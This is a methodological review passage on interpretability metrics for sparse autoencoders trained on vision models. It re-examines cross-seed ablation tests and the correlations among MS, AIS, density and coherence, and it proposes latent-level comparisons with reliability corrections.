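In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether SAE latents for DINOv2 and SigLIP have counterparts in an SAE trained from a different random start, using random controls. Li paired each latent with the latent in the other SAE that had the best-matching direction, subtracted each one's contribution from the patch tokens, and compared the resulting changes in the vision model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from the first latent.

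| Second latent | Pairs tested | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Match in another trained SAE | 2,560 in each of three settings | 12%, 41% and 70% |
| Match in an SAE with fixed random directions | 9,600 | 0 |
| Match in an SAE trained on random vectors | 5,120 | 1 |
| Match belonging to a different latent | 4,608 | 0 |

The control with fixed directions was almost certain to fail. Even the closest of several thousand random directions in a 768-dimensional space usually has a cosine similarity below 0.2 with a given latent, so removing one is very unlikely to have the same effect as removing the other. The SAEs trained on random vectors are a better control, because those vectors had the same variances and correlations as real patch tokens. Nearly all the pairs still failed, so passing depends on some structure in the tokens beyond their variances and correlations.

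This test distinguishes trained from random dictionaries very sharply, but it measures whether a latent's effect is reproducible, not whether anyone understands the latent. A latent that fires on the left side of every picture could pass. A measure can therefore separate trained from random dictionaries perfectly without measuring interpretability. Li also wanted to check whether latents that pass keep their names in the other SAE, but the object annotations covered too few latents to tell.

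### Comparing 27 configurations

Chiaburu and colleagues carried out the broadest test of agreement. They trained three types of SAE on the patch tokens of three vision models, using three datasets, which gives 27 configurations. They compared reconstruction (R²), MS and AIS, along with four properties of the dictionary and its activations:

- Density is the share of latents active on an average patch. The paper calls it "sparsity", although higher values mean less sparse activations.
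- Coherence is the highest cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary, ignoring sign.
- The out-of-distribution (OOD) score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between each direction and the closest real patch token.
- Connectivity is the share of pairs of latents that fire together on at least one image.

They counted a correlation as high if it was above 0.6 or below −0.6. Only the three pairs among density, coherence and the OOD score met this threshold. MS and AIS did not correlate highly with each other or with any other measure. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure of this kind is enough to verify that vision SAEs are interpretable.

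The correlations are weak evidence for their conclusion, though it may well be right. We can recalculate the correlations from the published averages, with and without the nine "vanilla" SAEs, which use ReLU and a sparsity penalty.

| Pair of measures | All 27 | Without vanilla SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Density and coherence | −0.91 | −0.09 |
| OOD score and coherence | −0.86 | −0.02 |
| Density and OOD score | 0.79 | 0.01 |
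| MS and AIS | −0.33 | −0.51 |
| R² and AIS | 0.22 | 0.12 |

All three high correlations disappear when we leave out the vanilla SAEs, so they reflect a difference between vanilla SAEs and the other two types, not a general relationship between the measures. Connectivity was exactly 1 in 23 of the 27 configurations, so it varied too little to correlate much with any other measure.

The other two types are TopK and matching pursuit SAEs. A matching pursuit SAE picks latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best explains the part of the patch token not yet explained by earlier picks.

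| SAE type | Density | Coherence | Average MS | Average AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% | 0.21–0.31 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.75–1.00 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.84–0.99 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

The SAE type accounts for about 77% of the variation in AIS between configurations, so the 27 averages are more like three groups than 27 independent observations. AIS is also lowest at the middle density, and a correlation coefficient can miss a nonlinear pattern like that.

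### Dictionaries that may have kept their random directions

The vanilla SAEs were barely sparse, with about 6,000 of their 12,288 latents active on every patch. Their coherence is also suspicious because it was the same on all three datasets, at 0.3146 for DINOv2 and 0.2111 for both of the other vision models. Training on different data should have changed these values at least slightly. The values are close to those expected from 12,288 random directions, which are about 0.3 in DINOv2's 384 dimensions and 0.2 in the other models' 768.

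The simplest explanation is that the vanilla dictionaries kept the random directions they started with, and training changed only their encoders. This is also consistent with the density, because the encoder centres each latent's input around zero before the ReLU, so about half the latents would be active before any training. Such dictionaries could still reconstruct well, because 6,000 random directions are more than enough to rebuild a vector of 768 numbers.

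If this is correct, a third of the configurations resemble the partly random controls of Korznikov and colleagues. Yet the vanilla SAEs had a much higher AIS than the TopK SAEs. The vanilla encoders may have learned something useful, or AIS may be high for latents that respond to broad visual properties, whether or not the SAE learned them. Calculating AIS for a completely untrained SAE would help separate these explanations. The control with shuffled captions doesn't separate them, because it tests whether the captions contain information about a latent's activations. They could contain such information for an untrained latent too, since it also responds to what is in the image.

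### Why MS hardly had a chance to agree

Chiaburu and colleagues calculated MS by dividing by the number of image pairs, as in the earlier preprint, so the score depends heavily on how often and how strongly a latent fires. This shows in the results, where the densest SAE type had the highest MS and the sparsest had the lowest in all nine combinations of vision model and dataset. Pach and colleagues found the opposite when they varied the number of active latents in their own SAEs, with sparser SAEs having higher MS.

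Chiaburu and colleagues also used a different image encoder to measure similarity for each model: SigLIP for latents from the supervised vision transformer, that transformer for latents from DINOv2, and DINOv2 for latents from SigLIP. For every SAE type and dataset, MS was highest for the latents scored with SigLIP and lowest for those scored with DINOv2, with an average difference of about tenfold. Encoders differ in how similar they rate unrelated images, so much of this gap may come from the choice of scoring encoder. Of the three datasets, CUB also gave the highest MS every time, probably because all its images show birds.

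Because so many other things influence MS, its correlation of −0.33 with AIS is very weak evidence about whether the two scores agree on which latents are interpretable. Chiaburu and colleagues present another result as evidence of disagreement, but it has the same problem. At all four DINOv2 layers they tested on CUB, the model's own neurons had a higher MS than the SAE latents but a lower AIS. In the final layer, for instance, neurons and latents had an MS of 0.060 and 0.050 and an AIS of 0.28 and 0.35, respectively. But neurons are active on most images, which raises MS under this formula. In the three earlier layers, the neurons' average AIS also excludes 127 to 181 units whose score was undefined.

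Klotz and colleagues also compared their two measures, concept matching and the TAPAScore, across SAE types and dictionary sizes. The measures correlated positively on birds. On scenes, the correlation was near zero when they matched groups of latents to each object and negative when they matched single latents. This comparison is more direct because both scores concern the same matched latents, but it still uses one average per SAE. Both scores also depend on how often latents fire, which changes with dictionary size.

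### What a latent-by-latent comparison would need

Two measures can rank the latents within each dictionary the same way even when their averages for whole dictionaries disagree. Suppose three latents in dictionary A have MS values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and AIS values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. In dictionary B, three latents have MS values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and AIS values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Both measures give the same ranking within each dictionary, but dictionary B has the higher average MS and the lower average AIS. Averages can also agree when the scores for individual latents don't, so the agreement between the two human tasks across six vision models doesn't show that their results agree for individual latents.

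Chiaburu and colleagues could check this without new experiments. They already calculated AIS for 200 latents in each of 27 dictionaries, and MS depends only on each latent's activations and the similarities between images. They could recalculate MS with the corrected formula, find its rank correlation with AIS within each dictionary, and average the 27 correlations. This would remove the effects of dataset, vision model and SAE type.

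It would not remove the effect of firing frequency, which can influence both scores within a dictionary. The 200 latents were also the most active ones, so the result might not hold for rare latents. A new study could draw latents at random from several bands of firing frequency and compare the measures within each band. Filus and Pokuciński did compare MS and TMS latent by latent, but both scores measure how similar a latent's images are.

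The researchers would also need to know how reliable each score is. They could calculate each score twice for every latent, using separate halves of the images, and see how well the two versions agree. If the reliabilities are R₁ and R₂, and the errors in the two scores are unrelated, the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

If two measures had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, their observed correlation would be only 0.63 even if they would agree perfectly without noise. AIS uses just ten test images per latent, so its scores may be noisy, and a low correlation with MS might come from that noise rather than from a real disagreement.

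Researchers could run both tests at once by adding latents from an untrained SAE to the same sample. They could match trained and untrained latents by how often they fire, then mix them without telling the human participants or the language models which are which. Even if people could describe and predict the trained latents much better, and a cheaper score separated the two groups equally well, that score might only be detecting training. It would also need to predict which trained latents people understand.
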